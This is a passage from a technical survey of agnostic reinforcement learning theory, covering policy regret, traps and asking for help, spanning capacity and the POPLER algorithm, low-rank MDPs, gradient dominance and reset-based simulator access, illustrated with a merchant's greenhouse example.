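Each term in the minimum corresponds to a method that nearly achieves it. A learner can run random episodes, test every policy separately, or learn the transitions and rewards for each state and action. The bound is for the hardest policy classes. Some large classes are far easier to learn, and a measure called spanning capacity quantifies the difference. Assumptions about the environment can also make learning easier. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (2021) gives an agnostic bound that is polynomial in the horizon if a small number of factors determine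 the transition probabilities. The bound is exponential in that number, called the rank, and this dependence is nearly unavoidable.

### When the environment responds

In these results, nothing the merchant did last season affects this one. But customers remember what the merchant did. Suppose the merchant sets a high or low price for seed each day, and customers stay away the day after a high price. The merchant's losses are as follows.

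| Yesterday's price | Loss from a high price today | Loss from a low price today |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.3 |

On any given day, the high price is better than the low price by 0.1. But in the long run, charging the high price every day leads to a loss of 0.9 a day, compared with 0.3 for the low price.

Ordinary regret doesn't register this difference. Let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the loss on day $t$, which may depend on all the actions so far. Ordinary regret compares the merchant's loss with the sum of $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y)$, which uses the merchant's own history. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that no one could ever incur this total, because it would require the adversary to react to one sequence of actions while the learner secretly played another. They define policy regret as

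$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)\;-\;\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y,\dots,y),$$

which uses the competitor's own history instead.

Suppose the price before the first day was low. A merchant who always charges the high price loses 89.3 over 100 days. Ordinary regret compares this with the 99.3 the merchant would have lost by charging the low price each day after the same history, so the merchant has no ordinary regret. But a merchant who always charged the low price would have lost 30, so the policy regret is 59.3.

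The ordinary regret against "always high" is 0.1 times the number of days at the low price, so any learner whose ordinary regret grows more slowly than $T$ must charge the high price nearly every day. Exp3 has such a guarantee, even against an adversary that reacts, so it ends up with the worse price. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether small policy regret implies small ordinary regret. In this example a learner cannot have both, because each day at the high price adds about 0.6 to the policy regret.

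Policy regret is the better measure, but without further assumptions no learner can guarantee that it stays small. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary whose losses depend on the learner's first action. Suppose the merchant's algorithm is at least as likely to start with the high price as with the low one. The only buyer leaves forever if the first price is high, and otherwise buys every day at any price. With probability at least one half, the merchant then loses 1 a day from the second day on, while a competitor who always charges the low price loses nothing, so the policy regret is at least $(T-1)/2$. The ordinary regret is zero because no later price makes any difference. If the algorithm is more likely to start with the low price, a buyer who leaves forever when the first price is low gives the same result.

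### Bounded memory

The situation improves if old actions eventually stop mattering. An adversary has memory $m$ if each loss depends only on the current action and the $m$ before it. The customers in the table have memory 1. Arora and colleagues turn any bandit algorithm with small ordinary regret into one with small policy regret by making it act more slowly:

1. Ask the algorithm for an action, and repeat that action for $\tau$ rounds, where $\tau>m$.
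2. Give the algorithm the average loss over those rounds as if it were the loss from a single round.
3. Ask for the next action.

After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the adversary's memory contains only the current action. From then on the losses are exactly those of a competitor who had taken that action from the start. If the original algorithm has ordinary regret $R(J)$ after $J$ rounds, the policy regret of the slower one is at most

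$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau .$$

Longer batches reduce the share of contaminated rounds but leave the algorithm with fewer decisions to learn from. For Exp3 with $A$ actions, the best batch length gives a policy regret bound of about $(m+1)(7A\ln A)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. A merchant with two prices and 10,000 days would hold each price for ten days, and the bound would be about 2,000, or 0.2 a day. This rules out always charging the high price, which has a policy regret of about 0.6 a day.

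The guarantee requires no model of the customers. The merchant could instead treat the last $m$ prices as the state of an MDP, but the number of states would grow exponentially in $m$, while this bound grows only linearly. The drawback is that the competitors are very simple, since each takes the same action forever.

*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved that no learner with bandit feedback can guarantee an exponent below 2/3, even if the adversary's only reaction is to add one unit of loss whenever the learner changes its action. If the learner could see the losses of all the actions, the rate for switching costs would return to $\sqrt T$. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) showed that this extra feedback would not improve the rate for bounded-memory adversaries in general.

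The same idea extends from single actions to policies. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), an opponent chooses its policy for each episode by applying a fixed rule to the learner's last $m$ policies, so its response stops changing once the learner has repeated a policy for $m$ episodes. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024), the opponent always plays the most damaging response to the learner's current policy. The best policy is then the one with the best worst case, which in a two-player zero-sum game is an equilibrium strategy. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) also allows the competitor's strategy to change over time.

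When a learner chooses among policies instead of actions, each episode again gives a result only for the policy that produced it. If the learner treats each of 1000 policies as a separate action and the opponent remembers one earlier episode, the bound for the slowed-down Exp3 guarantees an average policy regret of at most 0.1 only after nearly 400 million episodes.

### Two doors

Bounded memory guarantees that the effects of a mistake are temporary. Suppose instead that a learner must choose between two doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 a day forever, and the other leads to a room that gives no reward. Neither room has an exit. The learner knows all this, but not which door leads to which room.

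If the learner opens the left door with probability $p$, its expected regret over $T$ days is $(1-p)T$ if the reward is in the left room and $pT$ if it is in the right one. The larger of these is at least $T/2$. The best policy in hindsight collects a total reward of $T$, and no learner can come close to that in both cases, because it observes nothing that distinguishes them until after it has made the only choice that matters. The merchant whose buyer never forgets the first price faces the same problem.

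*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a similar example with two environments. In the first, one action gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps choosing it, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the effects of the actions are swapped. Kosoy calls the bad state a *trap*, meaning that regret must grow linearly once the agent reaches it. The learner's class contains only these two environments, and one of them is exactly right, so misspecification doesn't cause the linear regret. Traps prevent realizable learners as well as agnostic ones from matching the best policy in hindsight.

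Most theory avoids this problem by assumption. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), which calls the two-door problem "Heaven or Hell", sorts the assumptions into groups. One is that time is divided into episodes and the learner returns to the start after each. A learner that returns to the two doors every episode needs only one bad episode to find out which is which. Resets thus make learning possible, but it can still take a very large number of episodes. In the combination lock, a row of $H$ doorways in which every wrong choice leads to a trap that lasts until the end of the episode, a learner with only two doors in each place may need about $2^H$ attempts, or more if the reward is noisy.

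Another approach is to measure regret only from the learner's current situation. A learner in the bad room then has no further regret. Kosoy observes that algorithms with this kind of guarantee for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they have to try everything.

### Recoverable environments

A third option is to assume that there are no traps. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, asked how little one has to assume about environments in which observations and rewards may depend on the entire history. They call an environment *recoverable* if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy can still achieve the best possible long-run average reward. (Strictly, they use the upper limit of the average, which may keep fluctuating.)

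Recoverability is not quite enough, because recovery may be too slow. Suppose the merchant's old crop pays 1 a day, and a new crop pays nothing at first. In some environments, the new crop starts to pay 2 a day once the merchant has grown it for more consecutive days than the total spent on the old crop. This happens only if the merchant has grown the old crop for at least $s$ days, where $s$ differs between environments. In one other environment, the new crop never pays.

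A merchant who wants to do well in all of these environments has to keep testing the new crop, since a failed test might mean only that $s$ is larger. But each test requires more days without income than the merchant has spent on the old crop so far. If the new crop never pays, each test lowers the average reward to 1/2 or less, while growing only the old crop would have earned 1. So no policy achieves the best long-run average in all of these environments, even though the merchant can recover from any mistake in each of them.

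Ryabko and Hutter therefore also require fast recovery. In a *value-stable* environment, an agent that has taken $k$ bad actions and then learns the truth can limit how much further it falls behind an agent that acted optimally from the start. Apart from an arbitrarily small loss per step, it can keep this further loss to an amount that grows more slowly than $k$. A finite-state MDP is value-stable if some policy keeps returning to every state. For any countable list of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best long-run average reward in all of them.

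The policy acts as if one environment on the list were the true one, but occasionally it tries out another in which it would earn a higher reward. If the higher reward does not appear, the policy eventually rules that environment out. Because recovery is fast, the reward lost in failed trials becomes a vanishing share of the total.

This theorem covers the realizable case, since the true environment has to be on the list, and it gives no rate of convergence. The result for bounded memory is closer to an agnostic counterpart. It also assumes that the learner can recover, here within $m$ rounds, but it doesn't otherwise restrict how the losses arise. Its guarantee is weaker, because it compares the learner with the best constant action instead of the best possible behaviour.

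For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter offer a weaker goal, the average reward an agent can still secure after the worst possible start. In the two-door problem, that reward is zero.

### Asking for help

An agent can also avoid traps if someone else knows where they are. In Kosoy's setting, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor, who never enters a trap and has at least a small probability of taking an optimal action. The agent maintains probabilities over a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and acts alone only when it is confident that an action is safe. If the agent's planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, Kosoy's bound on the average regret falls by a factor of 10, while the number of decisions the agent hands over rises by a factor of about 10. The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be on the list, so it too covers only the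 realizable case.

Even when an agent can ask a mentor for help, we still need assumptions about what it can learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, 2024) proved that in general an agent must either consult the mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But the agent can gradually become independent if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary online sense.

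The 2025 paper extends this to earning high reward in environments with infinitely many states, where an agent may never see the same state twice. The agent compares each new state with earlier ones and asks for help if the new state is unfamiliar. Its average regret relative to the mentor, who may be far from optimal, goes to zero. But if describing a state takes $n$ measurements, the total regret grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Reducing the average regret tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as many steps with one measurement, and $10^{22}$ times as many with ten.

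## Which policy classes can be learned with no assumption about the environment?

The combination lock shows that some policy classes need a number of episodes exponential in the horizon. Other classes are far easier to learn, even if they are very large and the environment can be anything. If the learner has a simulator, we can estimate how much data it needs from a single number computed from the policy class. That number is not enough if the learner has only ordinary episodes, and nobody has found one that is.

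### Spanning capacity

Suppose the greenhouse season lasts 30 days, and each policy leaves the heater off except on one particular day, when it heats if the thermometer shows one particular reading. With a fine enough thermometer, there are a million such policies. Testing them one at a time would again take hundreds of millions of seasons, and heating at random matches any given policy's choices in only about one season in a billion. But the policies barely differ, since each heats at most once a season.

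Jia and colleagues turned this observation into a measure. In a deterministic MDP, where each action in a given state always has the same result, every policy follows a single path. For each step $h$, count the pairs of state and action that lie on the path of at least one policy in the class $\Pi$. The spanning capacity is the largest value this count can take, over all steps and all deterministic MDPs:

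$$C(\Pi)=\max_{h}\ \max_{M\ \text{deterministic}}\ \bigl|\{(x,a):\text{some }\pi\in\Pi\text{ reaches }(x,a)\text{ at step }h\text{ of }M\}\bigr| .$$

The policies are deterministic, and each state belongs to one step, so the state includes the date.

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees one state, takes one action and receives a reward. The horizon is 1, and a deterministic MDP has one starting state with $A$ actions, so the capacity is at most $A$. The full tabular class contains every policy on $S$ states, so paths can branch at every step, and the capacity is at most $A^H$. It is also at most $SA$, the number of state-action pairs. The capacity of any class is at most the number of policies in it, because each policy reaches only one pair at each step.

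For the merchant's one-exception policies, the capacity is $H+1$. The default policy follows one path. Every other policy follows the same path until it reaches its special state, if it ever does, then branches away and leaves the heater off from then on. Only one new branch can start each day, so after 30 days the million policies have reached at most 31 pairs. If policies may make up to $\ell$ exceptions, the capacity is of order $H^\ell$.

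### Thresholds again

The number of policies and the VC dimension can both be poor guides to the capacity. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a blog post by Gene Li, gives the example of "open-loop" policies, fixed schedules that ignore the readings. For 30 days and two actions, the logarithm of the number of schedules is only 21, but the capacity is $2^{30}$.

The Littlestone dimension is a better guide. Suppose a class with two actions has Littlestone dimension $d$. At the first state, the class splits into the policies that heat and those that don't. As in the analysis of the Standard Optimal Algorithm, these two subclasses cannot both have dimension $d$. So if $N(H,d)$ is the largest possible number of different paths,

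$$N(H,d)\le N(H-1,d)+N(H-1,d-1),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad C(\Pi)\le\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{H}{i}.$$

For a fixed $d$ this grows like $H^d$. One-exception policies have $d=1$, and the formula gives $H+1$ again.

If the dimension is infinite and the policies ignore the date, the capacity is $2^H$. This applies even to the simplest class in the theory, where the merchant's policies all have the form "heat if the reading is below $t$", with the same $t$ every day. An environment can start at 20 degrees, move to 30 if the merchant heats and to 10 otherwise, and keep halving the interval of possible thresholds each day. After 30 days, the different thresholds have produced more than a billion different paths, although the VC dimension of the class is 1. A guarantee without assumptions has to cover this environment, even though no real greenhouse behaves like it. If the thermometer shows whole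 degrees, there are only 41 thresholds, so the capacity is at most 41.

### With a simulator, the capacity is nearly the answer

With a generative model, which returns a sampled result for any state and action the learner names, Jia and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed lies between

$$\frac{C(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{H\,C(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta},$$

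up to constant factors. The bounds hold for every finite policy class, not just the hardest ones.

The upper bound comes from a small change to the trees that Kearns, Mansour and Ng built in 1999, which have about $A^H$ nodes each. The modified tree simulates an action only if some policy in the class would take it at that point. A sampled tree has fixed outcomes, so it is effectively a deterministic MDP, and the policies in the class together reach at most $C(\Pi)$ state-action pairs at each step and $H\,C(\Pi)$ in all. Each tree still gives an unbiased estimate of the value of every policy in the class.

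For the million one-exception policies, about 3,500 trees are enough to find a policy within 0.1 of the best with 95% confidence. Each tree takes at most 495 queries, so the total is at most about 1.7 million. A single full tree would take more than 2 billion.

The lower bound uses the deterministic MDP in which the policies reach the most state-action pairs, with a slightly better reward hidden at one of them. Finding that pair is a multi-armed bandit problem with $C(\Pi)$ arms, so the learner has to test the pairs separately, even if it knows all the transitions in advance.

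The two bounds differ by a factor of order $H\ln|\Pi|$. For infinite classes, Li replaces the logarithm with the Natarajan dimension, which extends VC dimension to more than two actions. Spanning capacity therefore largely determines how many samples are needed to learn with a simulator, as VC dimension does for classification. But spanning capacity is always finite when $H$ and $A$ are finite, so the important property is how fast it grows with the horizon.

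### Without a simulator, it is not enough

A merchant without a simulator has to begin every season at the start. This makes little difference if the transitions are deterministic, because the merchant can return to any earlier state by repeating the actions that led there. For this case, Jia and colleagues prove nearly the same bounds as with a simulator.

In fact it can make the problem much harder. Their theorem holds for any sufficiently large $H$, any $\varepsilon$ between $2^{-cH}$ and $1/(100H)$, where $c$ is a small constant, and any whole number $\ell$ from 2 to $H$ such that $\varepsilon^{-\ell}\le2^H$. For each such choice there is a class of $1/(6\varepsilon^\ell)$ policies with two actions and a spanning capacity of at most order $H^{4\ell+2}$. Any learner that comes within $\varepsilon/16$ of the best policy with probability at least $7/8$ must, in some environment, use an expected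 number of episodes of at least

$$\min\Bigl\{\frac{1}{120\,\varepsilon^{\ell}},\ 2^{H/3-3}\Bigr\}.$$

When the first term is smaller, this is one episode for every 20 policies in the class, so the learner can do little better than test the policies one by one.

This theorem rules out any polynomial bound. Suppose $C^a\,\varepsilon^{-b}H^c$ episodes were always enough, for some fixed $a$, $b$ and $c$. With $\varepsilon=H^{-k}$, that is about $H^{a(4\ell+2)+kb+c}$ episodes, but the theorem's lower bound is about $H^{k\ell}$. If we choose $\ell$ larger than $b$, and then $k$ large enough, the lower bound exceeds the supposed upper bound for long horizons. In a more extreme case, Jia and colleagues take $\ell=\sqrt H$ and $\varepsilon=2^{-\sqrt H}$. The capacity is then at most $2^{O(\sqrt H\log H)}$, but the learner needs $2^{\Omega(H)}$ episodes.

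In this construction, each season begins with a seed variety drawn at random from $2^{2H}$ varieties, or about $10^{18}$ for a 30-day season. Each policy has its own heating schedule for a share of roughly $\varepsilon$ of the varieties and leaves the heater off for the rest. One policy, unknown to the merchant, is right. If the season's seed is one of the varieties that policy heats, and the merchant follows its schedule exactly, the crop succeeds with probability 3/4. Otherwise the probability is 1/2.

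Each variety is a combination lock, and the merchant will almost certainly never see the same one twice in any feasible number of seasons. The merchant therefore can't work out a variety's schedule day by day, as a simulator would allow. The readings don't help either. On each day a variety has two possible states, "no mistake so far" and "mistake already made", but they are labelled at random, so a merchant who sees the variety for the first time cannot tell them apart. The only evidence is whether the crop succeeds. A season can provide that evidence for at most one of the policies that treat its variety specially, because each of them has a different schedule for it.

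The capacity stays small because few policies share the same varieties. In a deterministic MDP, a path may pass through states of many varieties. Each time the merchant heats at a state of a new variety, only about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining policies would do the same. After $\ell$ new varieties, the expected number of policies left is $\varepsilon^\ell/(6\varepsilon^\ell) = 1/6$. Jia and colleagues use a probabilistic argument to show that some assignment of varieties to policies never leaves more than order $H\ell$ policies, so the paths soon stop branching. They don't have an explicit assignment.

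The theorem shows that the sample complexity of online reinforcement learning is not always polynomial in the spanning capacity. The result is asymptotic, and its proof takes $H$ to be at least 100,000, so it gives no usable figure for a season of 30 days.

### Sunflowers

In the hard class, any two policies disagree on a huge number of states. Jia and colleagues found a condition that excludes such classes, called the sunflower property. A class is a $(K,D)$-sunflower if there are

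- a core of at most $K$ policies, and
- for each policy $\pi$ in the class, a set of at most $D$ special states,

such that whenever $\pi$ acts for a stretch of time without entering one of its special states after the first step, some core policy would have taken the same actions. Each policy in the class is a "petal" attached to the core.

Suppose the merchant can choose whether to heat on days when the thermometer shows exactly 10 degrees, and leaves the heater off on all other days. There are $2^{30}$ such policies, one for each set of days on which to heat if the reading is 10. The core consists of the policy that never heats and the 30 policies that each heat on one fixed day, whatever the reading. The special states are the 30 states in which the thermometer shows 10 degrees, one for each day. From one 10-degree day until the next, every policy in the class behaves like a member of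 the core, because it can heat only on the first day of that stretch.

| Policy class | Spanning capacity | Core size $K$ | Special states $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit | at most $A$ | $A$ | 0 |
| One exception to a default | $H+1$ | $H+1$ | 1 |
| Up to $\ell$ exceptions | order $H^\ell$ | $H+1$ | $\ell$ |
| Free choice at one state per step | at most $H+1$ | $H+1$ | $H$ |
| Every policy on $S$ states | at most $\min(A^H,SA)$ | $A$ | $S$ |

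The small capacity of the 10-degree class, in the fourth row, depends on the word "exactly" in its definition. If the merchant may choose freely at every reading between 10 and 11 degrees, and the thermometer is fine enough, the capacity rises to $2^H$.

### How POPLER works

The algorithm that uses this structure is POPLER ("Policy Optimization by Learning $\varepsilon$-Reachable States"). It combines importance sampling, which can evaluate many policies from the same episodes, with methods for small MDPs, which learn transitions one state at a time. It takes the core and the special states as inputs.

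1. Run episodes from the start, each under a core policy picked at random.
2. For every policy $\pi$ in the class, summarize the data as a small chain whose nodes are the start, the special states of $\pi$ and the end. Estimate the probability of going from one node to another without passing through a third, using the recorded stretches in which the actions agree with $\pi$.
3. From this chain, calculate how likely $\pi$ is to reach each special state for which there is no data yet. If the estimate for some state is at least $\varepsilon/(6D)$, collect data there, by running $\pi$ until it reaches the state and then switching to a random core policy.
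4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no policy has such a state left.
5. Calculate the value of every policy from its chain, and output the best.

The core keeps the variance down in step 2. Importance sampling under uniformly random actions multiplies an observation by up to $A^H$. Here the multiplier is at most $K$, because at least one of the $K$ core policies would have produced each relevant stretch.

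Step 3 is necessary because the core policies may almost never reach some special states. For example, the greenhouse might be at 10 degrees on day 20 only if the merchant heated it on several earlier days when it was also at 10 degrees, but each core policy heats at most once.

Spanning capacity limits how often step 3 can happen. Each state-action pair has a maximum probability of being reached by any policy in the class. Jia and colleagues prove that in every MDP, including stochastic ones, these maximum probabilities add up to at most $C(\Pi)$ at each step of the episode. This sum is called coverability, and spanning capacity is its worst case. Each state added in step 3 accounts for at least order $\varepsilon/D$ of the sum, so the algorithm adds at most order $D\,C(\Pi)/\varepsilon$ states for each step of the episode. The special states it never adds are so unlikely to be reached that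 ignoring all $D$ of them changes a policy's value by only about $\varepsilon$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, POPLER finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class after a number of episodes of order

$$\Bigl(\frac1{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H D^6\,C(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^4}\Bigr)K^2\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta},$$

ignoring further logarithms. This is an agnostic guarantee in the full sense, and it holds in any MDP with any number of states.

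However, the exponents are large. For the 10-degree class, the bound grows like $H^{11}/\varepsilon^4$, since $\ln|\Pi|$ is proportional to $H$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, even if we ignore its hidden constants, this bound is lower than the one for completely random episodes only if the season lasts more than about two months.

Choosing a different core can make the bound much smaller. Suppose the season lasts 100 days and each policy makes at most two exceptions. With the core in the table, $K=101$ and $D=2$, and the bound is about $10^{16}$ times the logarithm. The merchant could instead use a core of 5,051 policies, one for each way to choose at most two days for heating. This core needs no special states, so $D=0$ and the bound falls to about $2.6\times10^9$ times the logarithm. The same approach doesn't help with the 10-degree class, because a core without special states would need a policy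 for every set of days.

Running time is another obstacle. POPLER builds a chain for every policy in the class, so its running time is polynomial in $|\Pi|$ instead of $\ln|\Pi|$.

The sunflower property is not enough by itself either. One counterexample is a class that has, for each path through a binary tree of depth $H$, a policy that follows that path and leaves the heater off everywhere else. The core can be the single policy "never heat", with the states along each path as the special states for that path's policy. So $K=1$ and $D=H$, but the capacity is $2^H$, and the simulator lower bound already makes the class intractable. Nobody knows whether every class learnable from ordinary episodes has something like the sunflower property.

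### An open question

The lower bound for ordinary episodes excludes a sample complexity polynomial in the capacity, but it leaves room for something slightly worse. In the hard class, the number of episodes is about $(1/\varepsilon)^\ell$ and the capacity about $H^{4\ell+2}$, so the exponent $\ell$ is roughly $\log C(\Pi)/(4\log H)$. Li's thesis asks whether an exponent of order $\log C(\Pi)$ is always enough. In other words, can every finite class be learned from

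$$\varepsilon^{-O(\log C(\Pi))}\cdot\mathrm{poly}\bigl(H,\ \ln|\Pi|,\ \ln(1/\delta)\bigr)$$

episodes? Such a bound is called quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only logarithmically. If the answer is yes, spanning capacity would still govern online learning, in a weaker sense than it governs learning with a simulator. If it is no, some other property of the class must matter even at this coarse level.

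A note on Li's website, *Question 5.1 on Online Agnostic Policy Learning*, listed the problem as open in March 2026. It describes a possible approach from the thesis, in which the algorithm discovers a core and special states suited to its environment instead of fixing them beforehand. The note also states that a polynomial bound holds for "product" classes, in which the rule for each day can be chosen independently of the others, but the proof is in an unpublished supplement. If this is right, the difficulty comes from classes that link choices on different days, as the hard class does.

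The question still appears to be open. In August 2026, Li settled a related question in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, with the help of GPT-5.6 Pro. That result assumes that the learner can start episodes from a wide spread of states and that its class contains an optimal policy, so it doesn't answer the question for ordinary episodes and arbitrary classes.

### Restricting the environment

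Threshold policies and most classes that people use in practice have a large spanning capacity, so a useful guarantee for them has to assume something about the environment. One such assumption is low rank. An MDP has rank $d$ if its transition probabilities have the form

$$P(x'\mid x,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(x,a)\,\psi_i(x').$$

For example, the greenhouse has rank 2 if every reading and action leads to a mixture of two fixed distributions of readings, one for warm mornings and one for cold ones. The thermometer may still have a million possible readings, and the learner doesn't need to know the $\phi_i$ or the $\psi_i$.

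*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations*, the 2021 paper by Ayush Sekhari and colleagues, gives a guarantee for any finite policy class in such an environment, at a cost exponential in the rank instead of the horizon. A simple case shows why the rank can take the place of the horizon. Suppose the transition probabilities, the rewards and the policy are the same every day. Under a fixed policy, a $d\times d$ matrix then describes how the mixture changes from one day to the next. It follows from linear algebra that from day $d+2$ onward, the expected reward on each day is a fixed combination of the expected rewards on the previous $d$ days. The first $2d+1$ days therefore determine all the rest. With rank 2 that is five days, and random heating matches a given policy for five days in one season out of 32, however long the season is. (Real estimates contain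 errors, and extrapolating can magnify them, so a full proof needs more than this.)

Jia and colleagues point out that when the rank is proportional to the horizon $H$, the lower bound in the 2021 paper becomes $2^{\Omega(H)}$ episodes, even if the environment is simple in the sense of having constant coverability.

They describe the two approaches as complementary. Spanning capacity and sunflowers restrict the policy class but not the environment. Low rank is a restriction on the environment, and it allows any policy class. A learner that relies on low rank is therefore agnostic about whether its class contains a good policy, but not about the environment. The low-rank assumption is milder than ordinary realizability because it doesn't require a list of models that includes the true one. But it can be false, and if the greenhouse has rank 2 only approximately, the theorem as stated doesn't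 apply.

### Assuming that small steps lead somewhere

Practical methods often adjust a neural network's policy in small steps that each improve its estimated performance. These methods don't have to search through a list of policies, but they can get stuck at a bad policy that no small change improves. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2025) assumes a limit on how bad such a policy can be.

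They work with costs instead of rewards, so $V(\pi)$ is now something to minimize. Future costs are discounted, and $H$ stands for the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$ for a discount factor $\gamma$. Their assumption, called variational gradient dominance, is that for every policy $\pi$ in the class,

$$V(\pi)-\min_{\pi^*\in\Pi}V(\pi^*)\ \le\ \nu\,\max_{\tilde\pi\in\Pi}\bigl\langle\nabla V(\pi),\,\pi-\tilde\pi\bigr\rangle+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{vgd}} .$$

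The inner product is the rate at which the cost falls when the learner begins to mix $\tilde\pi$ into $\pi$. So if a policy is much worse than the best in the class, mixing in some other member must reduce the cost noticeably. The constant $\nu$ sets how large this reduction must be, and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{vgd}}$ allows for policies that are worse than the best even though no such mixing improves them.

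With a horizon of 1, the cost is a linear function of the policy, so every class satisfies the condition with $\nu=1$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{vgd}}=0$. This helps explain why the agnostic goal is so much easier for a single decision. In the combination lock, if a schedule is wrong on two or more days, changing it on any single day doesn't improve it. The gradient there is zero, so the condition can hold only if $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{vgd}}$ is at least as large as the full advantage of the secret schedule.

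The algorithms share a simple loop. The learner runs its current policy and records the states it visits, with estimates of the future cost of each action there. It then asks an optimizer for the policy in the class that does best on those states, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the current policy, and repeats. For one version, Steepest Descent Policy Optimization, Sherman and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds with $A$ actions the excess cost is at most of order

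$$\frac{\nu^2AH^4}{T^{2/3}}+\nu H^3\sqrt A\,T^{1/6}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{vgd}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the error in each optimization, including the error from finite data. The horizon now enters only as a power, and the number of states doesn't enter at all. This result requires a convex class, one that contains every mixture of its members.

They also improve the analysis of Conservative Policy Iteration, a method from 2002 that mixes a little of a new policy into the current one at each round. They recognized it as a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for optimization under constraints. With suitable step sizes, its excess cost is at most

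$$\frac{8(2\nu^2+1)H^3}{T}+2\nu\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{vgd}},$$

where the earlier analysis gave a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. For $\nu=1$ and an effective horizon of 10, the first term falls to 0.1, or 1% of the largest possible cost, after 240,000 rounds. The class doesn't have to be convex, but the method has to store every policy it has ever mixed in, which is impractical if each one is a large network. A variant that approximates each mixture with a single policy avoids this but converges more slowly.

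The older guarantees for these methods relied on assumptions that imply the class contains an optimal policy. Gradient dominance is strictly weaker and can hold when the class contains no such policy. But it makes the guarantee less agnostic in a different way from low rank, because it restricts the class and the environment jointly. The same policies may satisfy it with a small $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{vgd}}$ in one greenhouse but not in another, and the learner generally cannot check this beforehand. Any class satisfies the assumption if $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{vgd}}$ is large enough, but the guarantee then permits an excess cost of the same size and may be vacuous.

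Sherman and colleagues estimated $\nu$ while training neural networks on four standard test problems, two of them simple control tasks and two of them simplified versions of the video games Space Invaders and Breakout. The estimate stayed moderate throughout and fell to about 1 or below as training converged. This is encouraging, but the condition has to hold for every policy in the class, and the experiments could test only those that training passed through. The experiments also didn't measure $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{vgd}}$. They treated the best performance each run reached as the best the class could achieve, so a run that got stuck at a policy much worse than the best in the class would still have produced a small $\nu$. Some runs on the two games did get stuck at local optima.

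## Do simulators, resets or experts make agnostic reinforcement learning feasible?

Low rank and gradient dominance are assumptions about the environment that make learning feasible. Many learners also have better access to the environment, through a simulator to practise in or an expert to consult, but most kinds of access remove the need for exponentially many samples only if the policy class also satisfies some form of realizability. The known exception combines two kinds of simulator access and works only in a special type of environment.

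### Kinds of help

A generative model can start from any state the learner names, but a merchant with a very fine thermometer may not know which readings can occur, and so which states to name. A *local simulator* can only return to states the learner has already seen and continue from there, like a saved game.

A *reset distribution* $\mu$ consists of one distribution over states, $\mu_h$, for each step $h$. The learner can start an episode at step $h$ in a state drawn from $\mu_h$, but it cannot choose the state. It is as if the merchant took over greenhouses partway through the season without choosing which ones. A learner with *hybrid resets* has both a reset distribution and a local simulator.

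Given a state $x$ and an action $a$, an *expert* who follows some policy $\pi_\circ$ reports $Q^{\pi_\circ}(x,a)$, the expected reward if the learner takes action $a$ in state $x$ and the expert makes all later choices.

*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) points out that many algorithms never reset a simulator to chosen states. In its demonstration on MountainCar, a standard test problem, the popular algorithm PPO learned a better policy with resets than without them, and that policy was still better when run without resets.

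### Measuring coverage

A reset distribution is useful only if it includes the states that matter. Let $d_h^\pi(x)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $x$ at step $h$. The *concentrability* coefficient is

$$C_{\mathrm{conc}}=\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,h,\,x}\ \frac{d_h^\pi(x)}{\mu_h(x)} .$$

If some policy in the class leaves the greenhouse cold on day 10 with probability 0.6, and the cold state has probability 0.1 under $\mu_{10}$, then $C_{\mathrm{conc}}$ is at least $0.6/0.1 = 6$. A loss that averages 0.01 over states drawn from $\mu_h$ averages at most $0.01\,C_{\mathrm{conc}}$ over the states that any policy in the class visits at step $h$.

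*All-policy concentrability*, $C_{\mathrm{all}}$, takes the maximum over every possible policy instead of those in the class. *Pushforward concentrability* looks at single transitions:

$$C_{\mathrm{push}}=\max_{h,\,x,\,a,\,x'}\ \frac{P(x'\mid x,a)}{\mu_{h+1}(x')} ,$$

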